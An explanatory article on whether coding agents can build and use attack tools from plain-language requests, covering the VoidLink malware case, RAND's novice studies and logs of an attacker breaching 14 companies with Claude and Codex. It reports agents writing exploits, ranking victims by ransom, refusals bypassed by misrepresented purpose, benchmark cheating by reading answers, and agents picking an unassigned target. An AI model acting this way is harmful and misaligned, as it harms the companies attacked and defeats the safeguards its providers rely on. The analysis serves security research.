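# Whether AI agents can build attack tools from a description, and who sets the goal

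## How a coding agent turns a description into a tool

A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and corrects programs in a loop, using files and a command line. The model itself only produces text, so ordinary software around it, called scaffolding or a harness, passes its requests to the computer and returns the results. Programmers use commercial coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to write and repair software from plain-language instructions. The same process can produce an attack tool, which is software made or used to break into computer systems or act inside them without permission. In the public cases so far, agents have done anything from part of this work to nearly all of it, and how much a person decided beforehand has varied a lot.

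The word "agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare several, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell agents. OpenAI stresses that an agent completes tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. The programmer Simon Willison's shorter definition suits coding agents well: "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In Willison's account, the user's prompt supplies the goal. But a prompt can leave a lot open, and an agent may pursue things that weren't in its prompt.

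### From a request to a working program

A specification describes what the coding agent is to build. It can be a single line, such as the harmless request "write a program that sorts the photos in this folder by month," or a full set of design documents, as it was for the malware framework VoidLink.

The scaffolding first puts together a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what OpenAI includes in it: the user's request, standing instructions, the name of the working folder, a note on which files and networks the agent may access, and a list of tools the model may ask for. One tool runs commands on the computer, and another keeps a plan up to date. The model then returns either a message for the user or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the scaffolding runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model replies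 without requesting a tool.

In one possible cycle for the photo program, the model requests a list of the files and gets back 400 names. It writes a short plan to read the date that the camera stored in each photo, create a folder for each month and move the files. It then writes the program and runs it on a copy of the folder. The program crashes on the ninth file, a screenshot, which has no camera date. The error message goes into the prompt, and the model changes the program to fall back on the file's own date. The second run finishes, but when the model lists the new folders, it finds photos from March 2023 and March 2024 in the same one. It adds the year to the folder names, runs the program a third time and reports that the program is ready.

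The user never mentioned screenshots or years. The agent got the missing details from the error message and the folder listing, which is why a one-line description can be enough for a small program. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives another example, in which a user asks the agent to fix some failing software tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, re-runs the tests and reports success, all in four turns. Bigger jobs take dozens of tool requests in sequence, and Bolin mentions hundreds.

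A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills it, the scaffolding replaces the history with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost this way, and advises keeping lasting rules in a file that the agent loads at the start of each session. Written design documents are therefore a more reliable way to guide an agent than a long chat.

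In this loop, the agent also fixes only the problems its checks detect. If the only check on the photo program were that it runs without an error, a program that put every picture into one folder would pass.

How often the agent asks a person for approval depends on a setting. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a command. In automatic mode, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it classifies as risky, without asking anyone. Recent versions start interactive sessions in automatic mode, so someone who keeps the default settings no longer approves each step.

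### What several agents add

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that divide a task and exchange results. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental version in Claude Code, which is off by default. One session, the lead, starts the other agents, creates the tasks and combines the results. Each teammate has its own context window, so no single one has to hold the whole project. The teammates share a task list and send each other messages. The lead can assign tasks, or a teammate that has finished can take the next free one.

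A team of agents can work without a lead. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes an experiment from February 2026 in which 16 agents did so for two weeks. He asked for a compiler, a program that translates the code programmers write into instructions a processor can run. It had to be able to compile Linux, and he gave a few points of design and left the rest to the agents. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder, did the work, merged it with the others' work and deleted the file. Some had standing roles, such as removing duplicate code, looking after documentation or criticising the design. The finished compiler was 100,000 lines long, cost just under $20,000 and could build a working Linux for three families of processor.

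For part of that time, running sixteen agents didn't help, because compiling Linux is one big task and every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, handle most of the files in each test, so that different agents met different bugs. Carlini reports that most of the human effort went into tests and feedback like this. Still, the experiment went well beyond what Anthropic had described in June 2025, when it wrote that most coding offered too little parallel work for teams of agents and that agents were not yet great at coordinating in real time.

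Teams of agents also make it harder to tell who gives the orders. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 framework, allows for cases in which an agent's user is another agent.

A teammate that follows its lead's instructions exactly may be carrying out a choice that no person made, and one has to trace the instructions back to find out.

### Building, combining and using

A coding agent with a command line can run nearly any program on the machine. If one of them reads the date from a photo, the agent can use it instead of writing new code. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the tools, permissions and systems an agent can use or communicate with its "action space". Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* that the breadth of this space largely determines which security tasks an agent can take on.

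Building a tool means writing new software, while combining means getting existing programs to work together, perhaps with a little new code between them. Most real projects do both. Even Carlini's compiler, which was meant to be written from scratch, uses GCC for one stage of starting Linux on common PC processors, because the agents could not make their own version small enough. XBOW, a commercial system that looks for security flaws, relies more on combining. According to *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), it runs existing security tools and other companies' language models inside its own scaffolding.

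Using a tool means running it on a target, and showing that an agent can do this takes different evidence than showing that it can build the tool. A finished attack tool shows that an agent could build it, but not that the tool works against a defended network. A break-in with ready-made programs shows skill in using tools, but not necessarily in building them. Writing an exploit, a program or input that uses a software flaw to gain access or control, is also separate from running it against a company, and only running it harms anyone directly.

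Researchers mostly study the use of such tools on prepared targets. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the player must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, which makes success easy to score. A cyber range is larger and simulates a computer network for practising or measuring attacks. *Cyber Ranges*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes ranges that imitate internet traffic and reproduce web pages and email so that people can practise safely and legally. In both settings, the organisers normally choose the goal and the target, so a high score is evidence of how well an agent plans and carries out an attack, but gives little indication of what it would attack if it could choose.

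A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems, for instance by limiting which folders it can write to and whether it can reach the network. It protects those systems only as far as the limits hold. Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 papers on security agents and concluded that the field has built agents that can act but has not yet set limits on their authority.

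### Five decisions

At least five decisions separate an initial intention from a finished attack, and either a person or an agent can make each one. An agent "decides" only in the sense that the model's output, rather than a person's instruction, determines the choice.

| Decision | What it settles | In the photo example | In an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | What the work is for | A tidy archive | Money, secrets or a passed test |
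| Target | Whose files or systems it touches | One folder | A named company, or whichever one proves weak |
| Plan | The steps and their order | Read dates, make folders, move files | Where to look first and what to do once inside |
| Design | What the tool does and what it consists of | Fall back on the file's date | Which functions it has, and which parts are new |
| Use | Whether and when to run it for real | Run it on the original photos | Run it against a live system |

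In the photo example, the user chose the aim and the target. The agent made the plan and most of the design. Because the agent worked on a copy, the user still decided whether to run the program on the originals.

"Autonomous" could describe very different ways of dividing this list between a human and an agent. A criminal might name a company, tell an agent to steal its customer records, and leave it to do everything else alone overnight. Another person might ask an agent to pass a test and approve each command without reading it, while the agent picks its own target, a company that nobody had mentioned.

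XBOW's makers called it fully autonomous and said that it needed no human input, yet their security team reviewed its findings before sending them to HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive reports of security flaws. Mayoral-Vilches takes the review as proof that the system was only semi-autonomous. That seems right about the release of the findings, but the review doesn't show whether people or XBOW planned the scans and wrote the exploits.

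The distinction is older than language models. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) separated self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more without help than their engineers allowed. The article also cites a US defence advisory board's view that the division between human and computer can differ for each function in a mission, which is the reasoning behind using a list of decisions instead of a single scale.

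Single scales of autonomy remain common, and they tend to leave out who sets the goal. Mayoral-Vilches ranks security systems on six levels by whether they can plan, scan, exploit and mitigate on their own, but not by who chose the aim or the target. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, goes further and leaves the goal with the human at every level, while the agent takes over interpreting it and breaking it into tasks. That is a sensible rule for a business, but it is too narrow as a description of what agents do, because the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion chose a target that nobody had given them.

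### Before coding agents

Automated hacking predates coding agents. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which programs attacked and defended software without human players. These specialised programs could not take a request in ordinary language.

The first widely used chatbots could only respond to a request with text. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) recounts that they also kept nothing from one conversation to the next. Someone who wanted a program asked for a fragment, copied it into a file, ran it, and pasted the error message back into the chat, doing the work that scaffolding does in an agent. PentestGPT, an early assistant for security testers, similarly suggested strategies and code, and a human carried out every action. Up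 to 2024 this was the usual picture of AI in attacks, with chatbots supplying pieces and people who knew roughly what they were doing putting them together. Researchers already had agents that alternated reasoning with action, but these were less common in everyday use.

That picture is out of date. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Adkins, Evron and Schneier, 2025) dates the change to the summer of 2025, when, among other things, seven teams' systems in a later DARPA contest found 54 new flaws in four hours of computing time. Even the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, is now out of date. It recorded no real-world attack that a general-purpose AI system had carried out from start to finish, and attributed this to agents losing track of long sequences of steps and failing to recover from simple errors.

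## A malware framework built from a written specification: VoidLink

VoidLink is a set of programs for keeping hidden, long-term access to Linux computers, mainly in cloud services, and stealing passwords and other data from them. *VoidLink* (20 January 2026), a report by the security company Check Point's research group, presents evidence that a coding agent wrote almost all of the malware, probably under one person's direction. The developer used a commercial programming product and methods that legitimate programmers also use.

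The case is mainly about building an attack tool. As far as anyone has reported, people chose the victims and carried out the break-ins.

### From a team to one developer

A week earlier, the company had described VoidLink as the work of more than one developer. Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink* (2026) describes a small set of unfamiliar Linux programs that its researchers found in December 2025. Many still contained debugging information that programmers normally remove before release, so the researchers thought they were looking at unfinished builds. The framework already had 37 plug-ins and was changing quickly. The report credits the developers with mastery of several programming languages and deep knowledge of operating systems, and suggests that they meant to sell VoidLink or were building it for a customer. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February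 2026* (2026), the first assessment was that a coordinated group had probably worked on it for months.

The revision came after the developer mistakenly left a folder on a server open to the internet. It held source code, test results and many planning documents. At first the documents seemed to confirm that there was a team, because they laid out more than 30 weeks of work for three teams. But Check Point Research had watched VoidLink grow much faster than the schedule allowed, and the documents had the uniform structure and exhaustive detail typical of a language model. They included files from TRAE, a programming environment from the Chinese company ByteDance in which an AI agent can write the code. TRAE automatically saves parts of the user's instructions, and the developer had apparently copied those files to the server along with everything else.

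Before VoidLink, most of the solid evidence of AI-written malware involved inexperienced people, such as the group FunkSec, or programs that did much the same as existing open-source tools.

### What the person and the agent each did

Check Point Research calls the method spec-driven development. A developer specifies what the software should be, makes a plan, and breaks it into tasks before letting an agent write code. For VoidLink, the agent also wrote most of the specification.

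The person started with goals and constraints, a small existing codebase and, apparently, a text file of ideas for the architecture. They first asked TRAE SOLO, the paid version of the product, for a design and a roadmap, and told it not to write the program yet. Some of the wording may have been meant to get past the model's safeguards, but the researchers could not confirm this.

The agent produced a plan like one a software company might draw up. The project's documents eventually filled eleven types of folder, including coding standards, bug analyses and weekly progress reports. The plan divided the work between three fictional teams, called Core, Arsenal and Backend, each with its own programming language. In practice, this split the software into three parts. Check Point's researchers describe a single agent doing all the work, so VoidLink is not a known case of a multi-agent system.

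The agent then seems to have worked through the plan in sprints, short stages that each end in working code. Each sprint had a list of features with acceptance criteria, and the method has the agent write tests to check its code against those criteria. After each sprint, the developer can save the result, try it out by hand, correct the documents and start the next sprint. If the agent later breaks something, the developer can go back to the last good version.

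It is less clear how closely the developer reviewed the code. Check Point Research describes the developer as directing, reviewing and refining the agent's work, much like a product owner, who decides what a software team should build. But the exposed files did not include the full conversation with the agent, so part of this description is based on how the method usually works. In *VoidLink*, an analysis for the security company Ontinue, Downing infers from the finished program that there was little oversight. The program's start-up messages number its phases up to eight, but phase seven is missing and two different functions are labelled phase five. That could easily happen if the agent wrote the parts in separate sessions and nobody compared them.

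There is better evidence that someone tested the code. Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* examines source code for one part of the framework. Elastic found the code in a separate collection of leaked files and attributes it to the same Chinese-speaking developer or group. The files include ten successive attempts at a single component and copies compiled for particular versions of Linux. Elastic's researchers conclude that a person set the requirements and ran the code on real systems, while a model wrote the first drafts and fixed them in response to error reports. This is compatible with Downing's finding, since a person can test a program thoroughly without reading much of its code.

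The person chose the aim and supplied the first design ideas, and the agent worked out most of the details and the order of the work. The specification was long and precise, but the agent wrote most of it, so its length is a poor guide to how much the person decided.

### How far to trust the numbers

The best-known figures about VoidLink are over 88,000 lines of code, a first working version in about a week, and a planned schedule of 30 weeks. The evidence for some of these figures is much stronger than for others.

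The line count comes from a test file dated 4 December 2025, and the earliest planning document is dated 27 November. File dates can be wrong, but Check Point Research gives some support for the later one, noting that someone had already submitted a compiled copy to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware, by then. If the agent wrote all 88,000 lines within that week, it produced about 12,500 a day, nearly twice the rate of the sixteen agents that wrote Carlini's compiler. Line counts are only a rough measure of the work, though, because they can include copied or automatically generated material.

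The 30 weeks are much weaker evidence. The number comes from the project's AI-written documents, and nobody measured how long a human team would have needed. The documents are also inconsistent, since the earliest plan was for 20 weeks. Check Point's reports don't give the size of the three imaginary teams, so it is unclear how much work 30 weeks represents. The January report was fairly careful and wrote that the source code "was presented as" a 30-week effort. In March, Check Point Research dropped that caution and wrote of what "normally would have been a 30-week engineering effort across three teams". Concluding that the agent made the work thirty times faster would mean comparing a real week with a language model's guess.

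The researchers' own mistake is a better reason to think that the agent saved a lot of time. They examined the software without knowing how it was made, and judged it to be months of work by several people. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, also thinks that the agent made a difference. It gives the reported development time as about two months, which it considers hard for a small team to achieve without an AI-supported programming environment. Neither judgement is precise enough to calculate how many times faster the agent made the work.

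The week's work also probably didn't start from nothing. Check Point's researchers describe the existing codebase as minimal and believe that the agent rewrote it entirely. But Cisco Talos found VoidLink victims from as early as September 2025, more than two months before the first planning document. Talos assumes that those victims had version 1.0 and that the exposed documents belong to version 2.0. If so, the week in November and December produced a new version of malware that already worked well enough to use. Neither company's report compares the two versions, so it isn't clear how much the agent could reuse from the first.

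The software was also unfinished after a week. Check Point Research claimed in its January report that by then VoidLink had a first functional implant, the part that runs on a victim's computer. Other parts came later. Among the plug-ins that the researchers examined, one only tested the plug-in system, and another would not have worked because it was compiled for the wrong operating system. In February, Talos called the framework a "near-production-ready proof of concept", a slightly weaker description than "deployment-ready" in Check Point's March digest.

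The developer's skill matters too, because an expert may get results from an agent that a beginner could not. Both of Check Point's January reports describe a capable developer. Sysdig's *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026) agrees, citing knowledge of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and signs of practical experience with attacks. Some of this evidence is circular, because the first report inferred mastery of several programming languages from code that, a week later, turned out to be mostly the agent's. The person's choice of method, the initial architecture and the testing on real systems are better signs of expertise, and together they make it likely that the developer knew the field well. Elastic's researchers suggest that someone who understands the concepts but cannot program a kernel could now get similar results, which may be true, but VoidLink is weak evidence for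 it.

Almost everything known about the exposed planning files comes from one company, Check Point Research. It credits an outside researcher, who uses the name huairenWRLD, with also investigating the case, but the dates, the instructions to the agent and the conclusion that there was one developer all rest on Check Point's own reading of the files. In January it wrote that a single person was "likely" behind VoidLink, and in March it stated this as fact.

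In one test, the researchers gave the planning documents to the standard version of TRAE and had it implement the framework sprint by sprint. The resulting code resembled VoidLink's in structure and content, which strengthens the case that an agent wrote the original. The close match between VoidLink's source code and the coding rules could not show this alone, because human programmers can follow rules too. The result gives less support to the claim about speed, because the researchers skipped the design stage by starting from the finished plan, and the report gives no running time for the test.

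### Victims

Check Point had seen no infections when it published its first report. The evidence of victims comes from Cisco Talos, which reported on 10 February 2026 that a group it calls UAT-9921 had used VoidLink from September 2025 until January 2026. Talos believes, with medium confidence, that the group has been active since at least 2019, so it probably existed well before the framework. The victims were mainly in the technology sector, with some in financial services. Because the group scanned large ranges of internet addresses, Talos thinks it had no specific targets.

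UAT-9921 did not seem to use AI tools during or after the break-ins. Its members had source code for some of VoidLink's parts, which suggests a close link to the developer, but Talos could not tell whether the same people built and used the framework. Talos also could not rule out that the activity was part of red-team exercises, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to test their defences.

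Elastic Security Labs cites further signs of real use, including two server addresses in the leaked scripts. Elastic itself lists both as the operator's, so they are evidence that someone had set up the equipment for an attack, but they give little information about who was attacked, if anyone.

The September attacks also cannot have used software that the agent wrote in late November. Some later attacks may have, but Talos does not say which version they involved. So there is evidence that VoidLink was used against real organisations, but no public proof that the version documented in the planning files did any harm.

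### Recognising AI-written malware from the code

On 16 January, Sysdig estimated from VoidLink's code alone that there was a 70 to 80 percent probability that AI had helped write it. This was four days before Check Point Research revised its own assessment, so Check Point overstates when it says the AI's role was "invisible" until the developer's mistake exposed it. The Hacker News (2026) credits Sysdig as the first to point out the likely use of AI. Sysdig's analysts had noticed that debugging messages had exactly the same format in every module, all the interfaces were labelled "v3", some responses filled in every possible field, and "John Doe" appeared as a placeholder.

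Sysdig underestimated how much the AI had done. It thought a skilled developer had most likely designed the framework and used a model to speed up routine parts, such as templates and logging. The planning files suggest that the agent also worked out most of the architecture and wrote nearly all the code. Downing and Elastic's researchers found many more signs of AI authorship, but they published after Check Point's announcement and knew what to look for.

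The code revealed so little partly because a compiled program contains less of its author's style than the source code does. Compiling normally removes the comments, which were some of Elastic's best evidence. A detailed specification hides the author further. In its test, Check Point Research observed that the model still influenced the style and quality of the code, but that precise documents left it less room for interpretation. An agent that follows strict coding rules writes consistent, orderly code, as a disciplined team of programmers does, which may be why the framework looked like a team's work at first.

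Judgements about whether a person or a language model wrote code depend heavily on the reader, and even experts can interpret the same kind of clue in opposite ways. Sysdig took the technically precise Chinese comments in VoidLink's code as evidence of a human expert. Elastic Security Labs took the tutorial-like Chinese comments in related source code as evidence of a language model, reasoning that an experienced kernel programmer would be unlikely to explain such basic steps. Both could be right about the comments they saw.

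Cruder AI-generated malware is easier to recognise. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) reports on a script that the security company Huntress recovered from a break-in on 3 June. The attacker had apparently not cleaned up the script, which still had a placeholder where a server name should have been, too many colours in its output, and the words "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED" in its title.

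This makes it hard to count how often attackers use AI to write malware. A count based on style will include more careless users than careful ones, and may include human programmers who write in a similar way. Criminals' online forums have the same bias. Check Point Research found mostly unsophisticated requests there, and noted that people who combine expertise with a structured method leave far fewer traces. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) adds that every AI-assisted operation it covers was discovered through an attacker's mistake or through monitoring by an AI provider. An attacker who avoids such mistakes and runs a model privately may never appear in the figures.

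Check Point's researchers recommend assuming by default that AI played a part in any new malware. That may be sensible for a defender, since it takes little effort and prevents surprises. But it doesn't help in counting AI-built malware, because it puts every new program in the same category, whether an agent wrote all of it, a few templates or none of it. The confirmed cases are better treated as a minimum, and the public evidence doesn't show how many more there are.

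## Unskilled users with vague requests: the RAND test and the break-ins at 14 companies

VoidLink's developer probably knew the field well, so that case is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with a coding agent. Two reports from June 2026 provide better evidence. RAND, an American research institute, tested whether an agent could solve hacking challenges when the requests contained no security knowledge. The research group OALABS recovered the logs of a seemingly unskilled attacker who had used two commercial agents to break into at least 14 companies.

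### RAND's study with human participants

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned RAND to study how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 157 participants that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The participants ranged from novices to technical users, some of whom had a background in security. Half could use chatbots running the leading models of August 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. Both groups attempted three attack chains, each a series of tasks that make up a complete break-in, and had up to eight hours for the harder ones.

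Access to AI made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a chain. On the easiest chain, completion rates were higher with AI than without it, by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical users. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI.

AI may still have helped the novices. If about half of the participants were novices, each novice group had about 40 people, and the 18-point difference amounts to about seven people, which could be chance. The failures on the harder chains are more informative, because they show that a chatbot of that time could not get a beginner through a difficult attack even in a full working day.

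Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think the chatbots helped more by teaching novices some basics and encouraging them to continue than by helping them carry out every step. Refusals slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and two in five of those had to follow up three or more times.

### The same challenges with a coding agent

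Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, report a re-test of the same challenges with Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model fees for all of them totaled less than $20. The researchers wrote prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and otherwise only had to step in occasionally when a process stopped responding.

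RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. That goes a little further than what the test showed, because the researchers ran the agent and no novices took part. The researchers knew that each challenge had a solution, and they could probably tell a stuck process from a slow one. Their requests were also clear, though they had no technical content, and a clear request is easier to act on than a confused one.

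Two studies of hacking contests give some reason for caution about how much AI helps unskilled users. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), many teams eventually handed entire tasks to an AI assistant. This tended to work for experts, who wrote detailed prompts, while novices' poor prompts led to errors and failures. Some less experienced users kept asking, hoping for a better answer. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a similar pattern at a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box, where 120 of 1,078 teams used agents. Experienced teams gained a lot from them, and less-skilled teams did worse.

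Together, the two studies suggest that the quality of a request can matter even when an agent does all the work. They don't show that beginners will always do badly. The first study found exceptions among people with little or no contest experience, and contestants work under a time pressure that RAND's researchers didn't have.

### What changed between the two tests

The re-test used newer models than the human study and replaced the chatbot with an agent, so nobody had to pass commands and results back and forth. Because RAND changed both at once, its results can't show how much each change contributed.

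An earlier experiment suggests the second change mattered a lot. In 2025, an Anthropic researcher entered Claude in PicoCTF, a capture-the-flag contest for school and college students, and began by pasting the text of the first challenge into the ordinary chat. According to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025), Claude solved it once the researcher downloaded a missing program, and went on to finish in the top 3 percent. Anthropic's most advanced model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was also one of the models in RAND's human study. So a chatbot could already solve single puzzles from a description its user had only copied, but RAND's chains had many steps that a person had to connect.

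Different scaffolding can also change a single model's results. In *Cyber Model Arena*, a benchmark from the cloud security company Wiz, the newer Claude Sonnet 5 scores 42 percent with one general-purpose scaffolding and 59.3 percent with Claude Code. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes a larger effect in tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen. Sonnet 5 initially ranked 15th of 18 models, but it rivalled the top model, Anthropic's Mythos, after the testers added software that connected it to hacking tools and kept it on task.

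Software like that contains decisions a skilled person made in advance, which is partly why its users can make short requests. RAND's result is more striking because Claude Code is made for ordinary programming.

### What the challenges left out

Nobody defended the systems in RAND's challenges, so an agent could make any number of clumsy attempts without risk. In a company, a security team might notice the first scan, disconnect the machine or cancel a stolen password. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include people who can detect and counter an attack, although such tests cost much more and the results depend on how good the defenders are. They think cyber ranges without defenders may soon be too easy as well. They also point out that AI may be helping defenders, which a test of attacks alone can't measure.

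A challenge also reveals things a real attacker has to find out. The player knows there is a way in, and the hidden text shows for certain whether the agent has found it.

An agent can find the hidden text without carrying out a successful attack. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined how 22 models had passed the tasks in another security benchmark. Under normal conditions, 37.1 percent of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the answer from the test's infrastructure. Without those passes, the average success rate fell from 41.5 to 26.1 percent. Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating a lot, but eight still cheated under the strictest instructions. If RAND's agent did anything similar, its results would overstate how well it can break into a system. Some of this cheating hardly matters for predicting real attacks, though,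 because an attacker can also search the web for a solution. The agents in the OALABS case did much the same when they researched known flaws.

RAND's researchers also saw one model use the progress a different model had made earlier on the same target, which saved time and money. Some of the times and costs in the experiment may therefore be lower than they would have been from a fresh start. If a company only partly repairs a system after a break-in, that system could also be easier for the next agent to attack.

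### The break-ins

OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* provides evidence from real targets. The owner of a hacked server noticed that the attacker was using the server to attack others, and gave OALABS a copy of the attacker's working folder. The attacker had installed Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on the server, so the folder contained complete session logs, including the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents ran and the models' written reasoning. There were more than 1,000 sessions, so OALABS had Claude write a program to help analyse them.

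The attacker had stolen the Claude installation from a software developer, who had used it for web design and other harmless projects. The attacker broke into the developer's server with Claude's help on 2 February 2026, and copied the whole server two weeks later. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the working folder also held other stolen copies of Claude, so the attacker probably did this regularly. Because the copy included the developer's old sessions, some of the 1,000 sessions may not be the attacker's, although OALABS describes them as the attacker's.

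RAND's first study was awkwardly timed. Its participants finished in January 2026 and its results came out in May, but by early February a person with little apparent skill was already using an agent in real break-ins. The logs show that this person used GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. These weren't the newest models, and Opus 4.5 is older than the version in RAND's re-test.

Most of the instructions were short and vague. Claude looked for services that the targets had exposed to the internet, researched known flaws in them, wrote exploits, checked whether they gave access, and collected data and passwords. Codex did less. It mainly researched the market for stolen access, reviewed reports and checked the attacker's own machines. The folder contained many tools that the models had written. The best-documented ones exploit particular flaws that were already public, so they are much narrower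 than a framework like VoidLink.

According to VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft*, the person provided targets, goals, credentials and prompts. By that account, the person and the agents divided the five decisions in almost the same way as in RAND's re-test.

| Decision | RAND's re-test | The 14 companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | The researchers wanted the hidden text | The attacker wanted money, and Claude suggested ways to get it |
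| Target | The researchers supplied a prepared system | The attacker supplied the targets, and Claude looked for the weak points |
| Plan | The agent | Mostly Claude |
| Design | The agent | Claude |
| Use | The researchers started each run, and the agent carried out the attack | The attacker ordered the work, and Claude ran the exploits |

The aim is the hardest part to attribute. The attacker set the general goal but relied on Claude for most of the ideas about how to reach it. After each successful break-in, Claude wrote a report that estimated what the data was worth, and in one session it ranked the companies by how much ransom they might pay.

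The safeguards also worked best here. OALABS counted ten policy blocks in the logs, nine from Claude and one from Codex, and most came when the attacker asked how to profit from the stolen data. The attacker got around most of them by misrepresenting the purpose of the work. VPN Central describes several refusals by Codex rather than one, perhaps because a model can decline a request without a formal block. OALABS's researchers still advise against making models refuse more. Legitimate security testers do much the same work with permission, and criminals could switch to older or less restrictive models.

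### What went wrong for the attacker

There is no sign that the attacker made any money. Kashif (2026), in *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*, reports a failed attempt to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* notes that OALABS found no evidence of extortion or sales of the stolen data. The attacker could have sold something without leaving a trace in these logs. But a list of ways to make money from stolen data is much less useful than a working exploit, because someone still has to find buyers or negotiate with victims.

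The attacker was also careless about staying anonymous. They asked Claude to edit a résumé that contained their full name and location, and later confirmed their home internet address while asking it about a possible break-in on one of their own machines. They then copied the agents and their session histories onto other people's servers. One owner noticed the files, which included records of the attacks and the attacker's personal details in the same folder.

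Some of the evidence that the attacker was unskilled is weak. Kashif mentions typing errors and bad grammar, but plenty of competent people type carelessly to a chatbot or write in a second language. A vague request can also come from someone who has learned that the agent doesn't need more detail. The attacker's dependence on Claude for nearly all the code and the mistakes with the résumé and the home address are better evidence. But the attacker knew how to run agents on remote servers and reuse stolen installations, so they were probably a beginner at hacking who was fairly comfortable with computers.

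Experienced attackers use agents too. Cisco Talos found that hackers of all skill levels worked mostly with closed commercial models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

### How short a specification can be

In both the re-test and the break-ins, a target and a rough aim were often enough. For a known flaw, many of the remaining details are already public. A security notice usually lists the affected versions of a program and the type of flaw, and sometimes someone has published a working exploit. The target's responses can also reveal what software it runs and whether an attempt has worked. An agent can use all this information just as the agent in the photo example used an error message.

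A short request therefore works best when the user wants something that many people have done and described before. The VoidLink developer, who wanted a new framework with a particular architecture, had to give the agent more to start from. With a vague request, the user mostly has to accept whatever the agent produces by default. That mattered little to the attacker in the OALABS case, who probably didn't care how the exploits worked.

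An agent may also miss requirements that the user never mentions. The attacker presumably wanted to stay anonymous, but Claude edited the résumé without keeping it separate from the attack logs, a precaution that a more experienced criminal would have thought of. This kind of gap is harder for an agent to fill than a missing technical detail, because revealing the user's name doesn't produce an error message.

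### How much known flaws explain

Known, unpatched flaws probably explain much of the success. The exploits in the OALABS case mostly targeted flaws that were already public, and companies that had installed the available fixes would have been safe from those. Beginners have attacked such flaws for decades, but they needed programs written by someone more skilled. Sperisen and colleagues point out that Claude Code can now write these programs on demand. They think it is reasonable to assume that unskilled people can already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon.

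But a public flaw can still be hard to exploit. Wiz finds that agents have more trouble exploiting known flaws, and finding flaws in large codebases, than doing most other tasks in its benchmark. In the OALABS case, the model supplied the skill needed to turn a public description into a working program.

The attacker used credentials as well as software flaws to get in. The attacker supplied some of these credentials, and Claude collected more from the systems it entered. A stolen password can work on a fully updated system, so it is impossible to calculate how many breaches up-to-date software would have prevented without a breakdown of how the attacker got into each of the 14 companies.

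What the 14 break-ins show also depends on how many companies the attacker tried. Fourteen out of 20 would suggest that the agents were good at breaking into ordinary companies, while 14 out of 2,000 would suggest that they were mainly good at finding the few that had neglected their security. Attempts can be cheap enough to target thousands of companies. Wiz reports that solved tasks in its benchmark cost an average of $0.77 and took an average of 4.3 minutes.

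RAND's test had no defenders, and the break-ins only partly make up for that. The 14 companies were real and could have responded, but it isn't known how many were watching for an attack. The owner of the hacked server did notice the attacker, which is how OALABS got the logs.

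## Human strategy and machine execution: the 2025 espionage campaign

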